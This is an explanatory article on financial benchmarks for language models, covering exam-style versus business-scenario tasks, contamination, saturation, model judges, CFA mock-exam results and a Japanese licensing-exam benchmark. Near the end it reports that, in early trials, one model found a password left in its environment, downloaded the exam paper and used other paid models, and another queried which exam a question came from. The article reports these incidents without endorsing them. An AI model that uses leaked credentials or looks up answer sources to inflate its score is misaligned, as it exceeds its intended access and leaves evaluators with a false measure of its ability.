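# Financial benchmarks for language models: knowledge quizzes and business-scenario tasks

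## What exam questions and business tasks each ask of a model

Financial benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare how well language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle money, markets and accounts. Some consist of questions with known answers, taken from professional exams or published company reports. Others reproduce the requests and assignments that reach analysts, bankers and investment apps. The two kinds require very different work from a model, though people tend to read a good score on either as a sign of financial competence.

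Two arithmetic questions illustrate the difference between exam questions and business tasks. *BizFinBench* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) prints them side by side to introduce its own benchmark, built largely from the queries of a stock-market app's users. One comes from Fin-Eva, a Chinese benchmark from 2023. A Mr Chen deposits 100,000 yuan at 1.5% a year, and the model must calculate how much interest he earns after two years. Simple interest is principal times rate times years, so he earns 100,000 × 0.015 × 2 = 3,000 yuan. With annual compounding, he would earn 3,022.50 yuan. The wording doesn't specify which method applies, but this hardly matters because the options are 3,000, 23,173, 27,754 and 10,943. Even the smallest wrong answer would require a rate above 5%.

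The other question is on how many days in August and September 2024 the share price of Baidu, the Chinese internet company, closed above $90. It comes with two tables of closing prices, in which each trading day has its own column. The model has to use both tables, match each price to its date, ignore the stock code, and count the closes above $90. It must then give its reasoning and answer in a prescribed machine-readable format. The correct answer is 6. Misjudging just one of the roughly forty prices would give 5 or 7, and the model has no answer options to check its count against.

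Yet the Baidu question requires hardly any knowledge of finance. Anyone who knows what a closing price is could answer it, and a spreadsheet needs only one formula. The question about Mr Chen's deposit at least requires the rule for interest. The Baidu question is closer to office work because it involves handling data, but a benchmark can make that part realistic and still test little financial knowledge. The two questions were also hand-picked for contrast. The benchmark that contains the Baidu question also has 990 knowledge questions that average 22 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of the one about Mr Chen.

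### Three kinds of item

An exam-style question is short and self-contained, has a known answer, and comes from a professional exam or imitates one. For a public-document question, the model must find or compute the answer using published material, such as a company's annual report. A business-scenario task starts from a real user's request, a workplace assignment or an operating procedure, and supplies the context a worker would have.

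| | Exam-style question | Public-document question | Business-scenario task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the question | Past or mock exam, textbook | Expert reading a filing | App user, practitioner, company procedure |
| Source of the context | The question itself | Published reports and tables | Market data, internal records, emails |
| Form of the answer | A letter, or true/false | A number or short passage | Anything from a number to a finished spreadsheet |
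| Method of grading | Answer key | Reference answer, sometimes a list of criteria | Answer key, list of criteria, human or model grader |
| Standard of success | Agreement with the examiner | Agreement with the documents | Work that a client or manager could use |

Many benchmarks fit more than one column, so the three kinds are better thought of as parts of one range. The Baidu question uses a real user's request and real market data, but its answer is a single number, as in an exam. *BigFinanceBench* (2026) has 928 questions by finance experts and grades the working in detail, but it uses only public material and describes itself as a "static, public-source approximation of analyst work". *FinEval* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2023) began with 4,661 multiple-choice questions on academic finance. It later added 1,434 on industry practice, 1,640 on security and 616 open-ended tasks that involve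 planning and software tools, so one average now covers both textbook economics and the use of a stock-data library.

In the business tasks least like exam questions, the context itself is the difficulty. Tasks in *BankerToolBench* (2026) start with a business request and end with client-ready documents, and the model must gather information and make judgement calls along the way. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) has models combine outside financial sources with a company's internal accounting and purchasing records. *DeepFinance* (2026) points out that a data room, the store of files a buyer inspects before a deal, almost always contains contradictions among successive revisions, long email chains and sparse meeting notes. Resolving such contradictions is part of an analyst's job, but examiners remove them because they would make the answer disputable.

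Grading gets harder as inputs become more realistic, which largely explains why most benchmarks resemble exams. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, across all subjects, in *Measuring what Matters*. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer. Multiple choice is easy to score, but models can exploit the format, and it resembles few real uses. Free text is more realistic but takes more resources to evaluate.

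### What can go wrong with a score

The review's main concern was construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A model that counts Baidu's six days correctly but gets the output format wrong loses a mark for numerical calculation, even though its calculation was right. Lu and colleagues estimate the error from mismatched formats at about 2%, which is small but enough to reverse the order of two adjacent models in a ranking. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined came with any evidence of validity, and only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

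Contamination means that test questions or their answers were present in a model's training data. A model that was trained on the question about Mr Chen's deposit can answer "A" without multiplying anything. One test for contamination hides a wrong option and asks the model to supply it. Nobody could derive the wrong option 23,173 from the terms of the deposit, so a model that produces it has very probably seen it before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a test on three models. The models reconstructed hidden options far more often in two older financial sets, xFinBench and BizBench, than in newly generated questions on corporate and personal finance. They also reconstructed some options in the new questions, perhaps because wrong options often follow a pattern, so the evidence for contamination is the difference between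 the old and new rates.

Benchmarks differ in how well they guard against memorised answers. For *CFinBench*, Nie, Yan and colleagues (2024) took most of their 99,100 questions from free online mock exams, had a language model rephrase them, and shuffled the options. This stops a model from relying on a memorised answer letter, but it is less effective against a memorised fact because the rule behind the question stays the same. A cleaner approach is to use material that did not exist or was not public when the models were trained: *JFinBench* (2026) draws on Japanese certification exams held in 2026, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses questions on annual reports that their compiler kept off the public web until release. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) acknowledges that the origin of its individual questions is only partly documented, which makes it harder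 to check whether models saw them in training.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), top models scored above 97% on mock papers for Level I of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, which leaves a better model less than three points of room to improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its error. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, none of them chosen for finance, showed saturation.

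That count deserves some caution because the index treats a set of n questions as if it had only √n, to keep very large test sets from dominating. On a made-up finance exam of 1,000 questions where the best model scores 97% and the fifth 95%, the index is about 0.85, which falls in the band labelled high. With the full 1,000 questions in the formula, it drops to about 0.005, or very low. Akhtar and colleagues found that this change barely affected the ranking of benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band. The index is therefore good for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but a poor guide to how many are saturated.

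Saturation, in which the top models all score near a benchmark's ceiling, differs from stagnation, in which their scores are similar but well below it. For example, five models stuck at 45% on a forecasting task have not mastered forecasting. Saturation is good news if the test was valid, because it can mean that models have learned to do the task.

Open-ended work has no answer key, so graders use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that often carry different weights. *BigFinanceBench* has 15,656 criteria, about seventeen per question, so a model that computes a margin correctly for the wrong year can still earn credit for choosing the right company and source. In June 2026 the best systems scored below 60% on rubric points and below 45% on final answers. The gap reflects correct work that grading only the final answer would miss. Rubric scores can also overstate a model's usefulness,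 because a bank would not send out a valuation that was only 60% right.

Benchmarks increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to apply the rubric. In FinEval, GPT-4o scored the long answers to the open-ended tasks for relevance, coherence, logic and overall quality. It had also drafted the reference answers, which experts then reviewed, and it was one of the models being tested. A professional exam would not let a candidate fill all these roles, but nothing shows that this affected the result, and a rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came first overall.

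### The early suites and the complaint against them

The first financial benchmarks grew out of research on text processing, and their tasks reflect it. FinQA (2021) paired expert-written questions with the earnings reports of large US companies. In *When FLUE Meets FLANG* (2022), Shah, Chawla and colleagues introduced FLUE, a suite of five tasks built on existing datasets, to evaluate their own financial language model. The tasks were judging the sentiment of financial news and posts, classifying headlines about gold, identifying names in financial agreements, marking where the parts of a document begin and end, and answering questions.

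*PIXIU* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept the sentiment, headline and name tasks, took questions from FinQA and its conversational sequel, ConvFinQA, and added a task in which a model had to predict from past prices and tweets whether a share would rise or fall. The suite, called FLARE, drew on nine datasets. Every model, including GPT-4, did poorly at the prediction task. FinMA, a small model trained on examples from the same nine datasets, beat GPT-4 on most of the other tasks but lost to it on questions that required calculation. FinMA's lead over GPT-4 at labelling headlines probably comes more from learning how those datasets are labelled than from understanding finance.

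FinEval, which appeared in the same year, uses exam-style questions from mock exams and textbooks in 34 subjects. According to FinEval's documentation, only GPT-4 averaged close to 70% at first. In the enlarged version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.9, compared with 85.9 for human experts and 30.1 for ordinary people. Newer systems have long since replaced both models, so these scores are out of date.

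Xie, Han and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier suites as narrow and built *FinBen*, the most ambitious of the early collections, from 36 datasets covering 24 tasks, including credit scoring, fraud detection and simulated trading in ten stocks. About 10% of the data was new. The rest came from existing datasets, including a credit-scoring set from 1994 and a 2014 collection of news sentences that FLUE and FLARE had already used. This breadth adds topics but doesn't make the questions more like the work people do in a bank.

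Later researchers made that complaint more strongly. Lu and colleagues marked FLUE, FLARE, FinQA and FinEval as not based on business, and criticized FinEval for testing static knowledge. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BizFinBench.v2*, called most existing studies "disconnected from actual business operations" and objected that the tests run offline, while markets change by the minute. By late 2026, the criticism had shifted to question answering in general. *DeepFinance* faults the field for relying on it too heavily and for checking only whether the final number is right.

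All these critics were introducing a replacement benchmark, and the replacements soon draw similar criticism. When Guo, Xia and colleagues enlarged FinEval, they described FinQA as of limited use in real situations, and in 2025 Lu and colleagues said much the same of FinEval. Anyone can confirm the factual part of the complaint by looking up where FLUE's sentences came from. But the source of the sentences doesn't show whether a model that does well on such tests will do badly at the job.

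The older suites also have advantages that their successors struggle to match. Xie and colleagues took FinMA's training examples from the same open datasets that FLARE uses because domain experts had usually labelled the data, it cost very little, and it covered many kinds of text. A test built from the same material shares those advantages. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2024) credits this sort of systematic evaluation with transparency and reproducibility. Two laboratories that mark a model's answers with the same script and answer key will get the same score, without relying on a judge's opinion. The profession also already uses exams to decide whom to admit. For that reason, Yang, Xu and Qi (2024), in *Financial Knowledge Large Language Model*, built a benchmark from two professional exams to find out whether models know as much as human experts. A bad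 result is also informative, because a model that cannot work out Mr Chen's interest should not be preparing a loan schedule.

Realistic tasks, by contrast, are expensive to run and often require secrecy. Running 25 models through the original BizFinBench, with GPT-4o as judge, cost $21,000 in computing. For the second version, Guo and colleagues could not publish the detailed standards experts used to review the offline questions, because the underlying business data was private. Outsiders therefore have to take the quality of those questions partly on trust, whereas anyone can check the arithmetic in a question about a two-year deposit.

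## Mock exams for financial analysts

Researchers have repeatedly used the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam to compare models with finance professionals. CFA Institute, an international association of investment professionals, sets the exam at three levels for people who analyse investments or manage portfolios. Successful candidates report studying for more than 300 hours per level, and many candidates fail. In August 2026, 47% of the 13,940 people who sat Level III passed, according to Free Press Journal's *CFA Level III Results 2026 Out At cfainstitute.org* (2026). A language model that passes all three levels has therefore passed exams that many trained people fail, but this doesn't by itself show that it could do their work.

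### What each level tests

Level I tests whether a candidate knows the terms, concepts and formulas of the investment business. It has 180 separate multiple-choice questions with three options each. CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level I exam* advises candidates to allow about 90 seconds per question. One sample question asks for a basic assumption of technical analysis, the practice of forecasting prices from past prices. Candidates who don't know that it assumes lasting patterns in prices have to guess.

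Level II tests whether candidates can apply this knowledge to a situation. They read 22 case descriptions, called vignettes, and answer 88 multiple-choice questions about them, according to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level II exam*. A vignette may describe an analyst's week or a company's accounts, and candidates must pick out the facts relevant to each question.

Level III adds written answers and concentrates on building and managing portfolios. CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level III exam* lists 11 vignettes with multiple-choice questions and 11 with written-answer questions. In one example, the candidate must choose which of three bonds best meets an adviser's objective and justify the choice. Examiners give full credit for a correct number without any working, and if a question asks for two reasons, they ignore a third. The examiners are charterholders, people who already have the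 qualification, according to CFA Institute's *Where Theory Meets Practice*.

Researchers cannot give a model the real exam, because CFA Institute doesn't release past papers. It doesn't publish the pass mark either, which varies from one sitting to the next with the difficulty of the questions. When a study reports that a model passed, it means the model beat an estimated pass mark on a practice paper.

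### Results from 2023 to mid-2025

The most widely used estimates of the pass marks come from *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues, 2023) and are based partly on scores that candidates reported on Reddit. Under these estimates, a model needs 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic to pass Level I, and 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic to pass Level II.

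Callanan and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on five Level I and two Level II mock exams. When asked for answers directly, ChatGPT scored 58.8% on Level I and 46.6% on Level II, while GPT-4 scored 73.2% and 57.4%. With chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step before answering, GPT-4's Level II score rose to 61.4%, with exactly 50% on alternative investments such as hedge funds and property. GPT-4 therefore only just met the Level II rule, and the researchers gave it a "decent chance" of passing both levels. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* describes the same result as a fail in its introduction and a pass in its table of outcomes.

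Step-by-step reasoning barely helped on Level I, and ChatGPT did slightly worse with it. Callanan and colleagues examined the questions each model got right when answering directly but wrong when reasoning. At least half of these errors came from missing or mistaken knowledge. If a model's reasoning starts from a false rule, the rest of its argument builds on that rule, whereas guessing among three options gives the right answer a third of the time.

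By 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus could pass Levels I and II but still did poorly on the written part of Level III. Mahfouz and colleagues scored GPT-4o at only 46.2% on that part that year.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering without being asked to, brought the next large gain. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,560 multiple-choice questions from official mock papers. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%, 89.3% and 79.1% on Levels I, II and III, against 78.6%, 59.6% and 64.1% for GPT-4o. When the researchers gave o1 relevant passages from the CFA curriculum, its Level III score rose to 87.7%. Some of its earlier errors therefore came from gaps in knowledge that a working analyst could fill by consulting a textbook.

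*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, July 2025) was the first large study of Level III with written answers. It tested 23 models on 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 written ones from AnalystPrep, a company that sells exam preparation. The best models scored about 71% to 77% on the multiple-choice questions, and their scores differed more on the written ones. OpenAI's o4-mini came first with 79.1% overall, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.9%.

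Those figures depend partly on the pass mark and the marker. The study gives the estimated pass mark as 63% in some places and 65% in another, so Palmyra-fin, a model trained specially for finance that scored 63.4%, passes by one figure and fails by the other. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mark the written answers, then had a certified human grader mark one full set from each model, 989 answers in all. The two gave identical marks on about 70% of questions, but the human's marks were 5.6 points higher on average. For o4-mini, the human's marks were 3.3 points lower. Under the human's marks, most of the passes would have stood, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would have finished ahead of o4-mini, by roughly 80% to 77%.

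### Six reasoning models pass every level

*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, from December 2025, tests the same set of models on all three levels. It uses 980 questions: 540 from three Level I mock exams, 176 from two Level II exams and 264 from three Level III exams. The Level I and II exams come from CFA Institute's own practice packs for 2024 and 2025. The Level III exams come from AnalystPrep's 2025 material, and half of their questions require written answers.

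The researchers kept the pass rules of Callanan and colleagues for Levels I and II. For Level III they required an average of 63% across the multiple-choice and written parts, a figure from an exam-preparation website, and set no minimum for individual topics. They ran every model twice, once asking for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. They used o4-mini to mark each written answer with a whole number of points, giving it the vignette, the question, a reference answer, AnalystPrep's marking rubric and the model's response.

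The table gives the higher of each model's two scores, in per cent.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.4 | 48.3 | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Grok 4 | 95.9 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.2 |
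| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 94.3 | 75.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6 | 93.2 | 81.8 | 92.0 |

All six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, passed every level, as did GPT-4o, a 2024 model without reasoning training. The paper's abstract mistakenly assigns the 97.6% score to Level II. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are best read as what models could already do a year ago.

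The improvement over 2023 is real and not the result of easier papers. The newer Level I papers contain fewer calculations (22% of questions, against 42% in the earlier set). But when the researchers ran the old models on them, GPT-4, asked for direct answers, scored 73.3%, almost the same as in 2023. The ranking of the best models is much less reliable, because GPT-5 led Gemini 3.0 Pro on Level II by only about two questions out of 176. The mock papers are behind a paywall, which makes it less likely that the models had trained on them but doesn't rule it out.

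#### Where the errors went

Arithmetic used to be the models' weak point. Levels I and II together have 55 questions on quantitative methods, such as statistics and the time value of money. With step-by-step prompting, ChatGPT got ten wrong and GPT-4 got five wrong. The six reasoning models together made one mistake in 330 answers.

Ethics scores improved far less. Of the 24 ethics questions on Level II, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the two Gemini models missed four or five each, an error rate of about 17% to 21%. GPT-4 had missed six. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 did worse than GPT-4, missing eleven each. With two more wrong answers, either model would have fallen below the 50% minimum for the topic and failed Level II.

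In one ethics question that GPT-5 got wrong, an analyst and his supervisor build a portfolio model for their own use. They show it to their employer's research director, who says it doesn't meet the firm's needs. They then sell it to a pension manager and tell the employer about the sale. GPT-5 concluded that both had broken the rules because they lacked prior written consent. According to the answer key, neither had, since they had kept the employer informed and offered it the model first. A compliance department would worry much less about an overly strict answer like this than about a missed breach, but the error counts include both without separating them.

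The oddest result was in performance measurement, a Level III topic, where GPT-5 got nine of the twelve multiple-choice questions wrong and Gemini 3.0 Pro got eight. Random guessing among three options would get eight wrong on average. Twelve questions are too few to prove much, but poor results on one topic can easily go unnoticed in an overall score of 75%.

#### How far to trust the written scores

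Model judges tend to favour long answers that sound thorough, and the study warns that o4-mini may have done so. The scores offer some evidence of this. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, which makes answers longer, raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score on the written questions from 86.6% to 92.0% and Grok 4's from 71.2% to 80.2%. The same instruction made little difference on the multiple-choice questions, where length cannot affect the marking. But the longer written answers may also have been better, because working through a problem helps with questions that need several steps. Human examiners give no extra credit for a lot of words, and "meandering prose" can hurt a candidate's score, according to CFA Institute's *CFA® Exam Quick Start Guide* (2025).

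The models would probably still have passed if o4-mini had graded their written answers somewhat too generously. GPT-5 had the lowest Level III average of the six, but it scored 75.0% on multiple choice and so needed only 51% on the written part to reach the 63% pass mark. o4-mini would have had to overmark GPT-5's written part by more than 20 points to turn a fail into a pass. In the July study, the model judge was usually harsher than the human, but that was a different judge and it was instructed to be strict.

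Some of the marks that GPT-5 lost are questionable too. One question was how higher inflation affects share prices. GPT-5 answered "negative", explained that rising costs squeeze profits, and made an exception for firms with unusual power to raise prices. The reference answer was "neutral", on the grounds that the effect depends on whether a firm can pass its costs on to customers. The rubric assigned three of the four points to the justification, and o4-mini gave none.

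In another case, GPT-5 had to calculate a private equity fund's carried interest, the share of profits that goes to the fund's manager. The reference answer starts from a total return of $240 million, but the figures printed in the paper give $260 million ($500 million returned, less $200 million invested and $40 million in fees). GPT-5 used $260 million, and o4-mini marked its profit calculation as flawed. GPT-5 still got the next step wrong by the key's method, because it reduced the minimum return due to investors after an early payout. But the last few points on a mock exam measure agreement with an answer key that can be wrong.

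### From passing the exam to doing the job

*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* concludes that the models it tested already have more "expertise" than entry-level and mid-level analysts need, and that they may reach senior level in future. Yao and colleagues state the assumption behind such claims when they match Level I to entry-level jobs such as investment banking analyst, Level II to equity research analyst, and Level III to senior posts such as portfolio manager.

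The exam levels correspond only loosely to analysts' jobs. CFA Institute's *How to become a CFA® Charterholder* distinguishes the levels by what candidates do with their knowledge: Level I is about knowing concepts, Level II about analysing situations and Level III about combining ideas. People can also be entry-level analysts without having passed an exam. CFA Institute accepts work experience from before a candidate joined the programme, so some people prepare financial models and value securities for a living before they pass Level I. The December study did not test analysts on its exams or models on analysts' work, so it cannot show how the two compare at the job.

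A person's exam results are reasonable evidence of whether they can do the job. CFA Institute bases the curriculum partly on what practitioners say they need, and someone who has spent 900 hours learning it has shown persistence as well as knowledge. More importantly, candidates have abilities that the exam never checks. Someone who can value a bond in a vignette can usually also find the bond's terms in a prospectus, notice that a colleague's spreadsheet uses last year's rate, and call the client to ask what she meant. The exam can leave these abilities out because people who can pass it nearly always have them.

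CFA Institute requires more than three exam passes to become a charterholder. Candidates must complete a practical module at each level, on topics such as financial modelling and Python programming. They also need professional references and work experience, currently at least 4,000 hours over at least 36 months. CFA Institute's *Work Experience Self-Assessment* specifies that those hours must relate directly to investment decisions or produce work that informs them. Passing all three exams is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a charterholder's job.

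Passing the exams is even weaker evidence of professional competence for a model than for a person, because a model's abilities don't go together the way a person's do. GPT-4o passed all three levels in the December study, but this didn't show banks could have given it their analysts' work in 2024. A person who knew the curriculum that well could usually also keep track of a set of files for a week, but a model's ability to do so has to be tested separately.

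The exam also doesn't require candidates to work out whether they have enough information, as analysts constantly must. Every Level II and Level III vignette contains the facts needed to answer its questions. Level I never offers "not enough information to determine" as an option and doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the best strategy is always to answer. An analyst who followed that strategy with clients would eventually base a recommendation on a made-up number.

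*RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tried to test whether models know when to hold back by removing necessary facts from CFA-style questions. One original question stated that a bond's yield would fall by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The altered version left out the figure and asked how large the fall would be. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 from the four options and put its confidence at 85. Across all the English questions, GPT-5.2 dropped from 83.8% on the originals to 79.2% on the altered versions, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, rose from 78.4% to 89.1%. Several other models also improved, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that performance fell consistently. Perhaps some models find it easier to spot a missing fact than to solve the original problem. The altered questions are a good idea for a test, but these scores don't settle whether current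 models know when to hold back.

People connected with the exam have raised other doubts. In *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, a post on CFA Institute's blog, Kanokogi (2026) writes that models do well on investment exams but remain sycophantic, tending to agree with whoever is asking, while deep analysis needs scepticism. A multiple-choice exam can't reveal this because its questions don't express the asker's opinion, whereas prompts written at work often do. In *Managing LLM Bias in Investing*, a report for CFA Institute, Tait and Pisaneschi (2026) found that the framing of a prompt changed some of the assessments that nine OpenAI models gave in hypothetical scenarios, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026). The effect was strongest for questions about investment losses and keeping clients.

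A high score is evidence that a model knows the curriculum and can apply it to a complete, tidy case of about a page. The exam doesn't test most of what the job involves, so a model that scores 97% could be either good or bad at the rest. A firm could reasonably have such a model explain a hedging strategy to a trainee or check which formula a valuation needs, though the ethics results are a reason for more caution with questions of professional conduct.

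All six models cleared the estimated pass marks, most by a wide margin, so the claim about entry-level to mid-level analysts is fair if "expertise" means knowledge of the curriculum. The paper concludes more cautiously that models have largely mastered the "codified knowledge" of Levels I and II. Shetty and colleagues, whose models also passed Level III comfortably, recommend treating models as assistants and keeping people in charge of financial decisions.

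## Licensing exams sat after the models were trained

The CFA results don't show how much of a high score is recall, because developers could have trained the newest models on the mock papers. Using an exam that didn't exist when the models were trained removes most of that doubt. Researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI built *JFinBench* (November 2026) from six Japanese certification exams held between May and August of that year, and tested 12 recent models on its 321 questions.

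The exams vary widely in level. One is a bookkeeping test that mostly commercial high school students take, and another is the national licensing exam for tax accountants. The table shows the two best models and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Scores are percentages, averaged over three runs without web access or other tools.

| Exam (2026) | Questions | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) |
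|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountant, first stage (May) | 93 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 84.2 |
| Tax accountant (August) | 40 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 48.1 |
| Financial planner, written test (May) | 65 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.7 |
| Bank counter services (May) | 66 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 90.9 |
| Nissho bookkeeping (June) | 24 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| Zensho bookkeeping (June) | 33 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Average of the six exams | 321 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 83.4 |

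### From exam paper to benchmark

Exam papers are PDFs full of tables, diagrams and blank answer forms, which ordinary text extraction garbles. The researchers' scripts so turned each page into an image, and Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed it with the layout intact. The scripts then compared the transcript with the characters stored in the PDF to catch omissions and invented text.

Next, the coding agent Claude Code wrote a separate program for each exam. Each program split the transcript into questions, attached the options and answers, and cropped out the diagrams. It also produced a page showing each finished question beside the original.

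One of the researchers, a native Japanese speaker, used that page to check all 321 questions. When the researcher found a mistake, the agent corrected its code and regenerated the question. In early versions, the agent mistook numbered conditions inside a problem for the answer options and left "continued on the next page" in the middle of a question. Checking took about two hours per exam, or 12 hours in total, so a yearly update is feasible.

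Each of the four question types is graded differently. For the 193 multiple-choice questions, a program extracts the chosen option. For the 87 short answers, GPT-5.1 judges whether the response is equivalent to the official answer, so "18 months" is accepted for "1 year and 6 months". Forms, which can have about 40 blanks, are scored by the share filled in correctly. For essays, GPT-5.1 lists the key points of the reference answer, and the score is the share of them that the response covers.

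Under the essay rule, a false statement loses no marks unless it contradicts a key point, even though a client who acted on it might lose money. The choice of judge had little effect on the overall results. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the answers, about 23% of the marks changed, but no model's overall score moved by more than 1.7 points and the ranking stayed the same.

### Why a leak can't explain the scores

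Only three of the 12 models have a reported training cutoff, the date when a model's training data is supposed to end. It is January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, March for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 30 April for GPT-6 Astra. All six exams took place after these dates, but developers sometimes add newer material late in training, so the cutoffs don't guarantee that the exam questions were absent from the training data.

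Release dates are stronger evidence. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, before anyone had sat the tax accountant exam, and still got the highest tax score. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after the exam, and scored lower. The nine models without a reported cutoff all scored below the three with one, so if any of them trained on the questions, it can't have helped much.

The tax exam lowers every model's average. It consists entirely of essays and long forms, including all 23 of the benchmark's essays. The researchers used official answer keys for only some of the papers, and the key for this one comes from TAC, a school that prepares candidates for the exam. Claude Fable 5's score of 79.4% therefore means that its answers agreed with about four fifths of TAC's key. A good tax accountant might also have left out some of the points it missed, but the study has no human scores for comparison.

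### Missing rules, not bad sums

The researchers had GPT-5.1 classify the causes of failure in answers that earned less than half marks. For most models, the most common cause was missing knowledge. A typical response correctly explained the purpose of a legal provision but failed to list the conditions it sets. Failures due to arithmetic alone were rare. One researcher classified 30 failures by hand and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 26. All four disagreements were over whether the model lacked a fact or had reasoned badly from it, so those two causes are hard to tell apart.

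The scores by exam fit this explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind Claude Fable 5 in Nissho bookkeeping, where most answers are computed amounts, but 31 points behind in tax. The tax exam accounts for about two fifths of the 12-point overall gap between them. Among the nine open-weight models, the larger ones generally scored higher, as expected if the exams mostly test how many facts a model has stored.

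GPT-6 Astra leads by ten points on the Japanese exams, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 58.2% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%. The researchers suggest that open-weight models have nearly caught up in the areas their developers prioritise, such as coding, but not in specialised ones such as Japanese finance. That is a lot to infer from one coding benchmark, but a Japanese tax office that chose its model from a coding leaderboard could easily choose the wrong one.

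### With the statute book open

People who work in finance can look things up, so the researchers ran the exams again with web access and a terminal for running commands and calculations. To do this, a model needs an agent harness, the software that lets it use tools and files over many steps. The researchers tried up to three harnesses per model and reported the best result.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
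|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 74.7 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7 | 87.6 |

Every model improved, and the weaker ones improved most. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4. In the runs that the researchers examined closely, models searched the web on 56% to 66% of questions but ran calculations on only 9% to 28%. They used the government's database of statutes more than any other site.

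Looking things up helped Claude Fable 5 with a public accountant exam question that asked which statements about Japan's corporate reporting rules were correct. Without tools, it answered incorrectly in all three runs because it relied on rules that an amendment had changed in March 2026, after its training cutoff. With tools, it searched one set of rules for a technical term and found nothing. It then tried a related set, discovered that the amendment had merged the two, and answered correctly. This took 39 minutes in the run that the researchers printed.

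#### Is a test of memory still worth setting?

The researchers defend testing whether a model knows the law by heart, even if it can look the law up, because access to tools hardly changed the ranking. The rank correlation between scores with and without tools was 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. They argue that stored knowledge helps a model decide what to look up and how to apply what it finds. The reporting question supports this argument, since a model that had never heard of the technical term would not have known to keep searching for it.

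But a simpler possible explanation for the correlation is that the developers who put the most facts into their models are also the ones who make them best at searching and reasoning, in which case stored knowledge needn't be what helps. GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K2.6 fit the researchers' argument badly, because they scored almost the same from memory but 13 points apart with tools. Their memory scores would not have helped anyone choose between them for office work with internet access.

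The harness can matter just as much. Kimi K2.6 scored 43.9% in its own developer's harness, below its score without tools, and 74.7% in another. The memory test is therefore useful as a quick first filter and as a guide to how a model will answer without looking anything up, but it can't replace a test with tools.

Web access also creates a new way for answers to leak, because answer keys were online by the time of the tests. The researchers told the models not to consult them and had another model audit the attempts. In one harness, 8 of 11,556 attempts ended with an answer that had appeared in a search result, though none of the searches had been for answer keys. The researchers scored those 8 attempts zero.

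In early trials, which don't count towards the scores, the researchers accidentally left out the diagrams for an inheritance-tax question and left in a password for a paid service that gives access to other language models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the password, downloaded the exam paper and used other models to read the diagrams. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 59 calls to the service, including one query about which past or mock exam the question came from. Nobody had forbidden this, but a score earned that way would not have measured one model's knowledge of inheritance tax.

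### Signs that older questions have leaked

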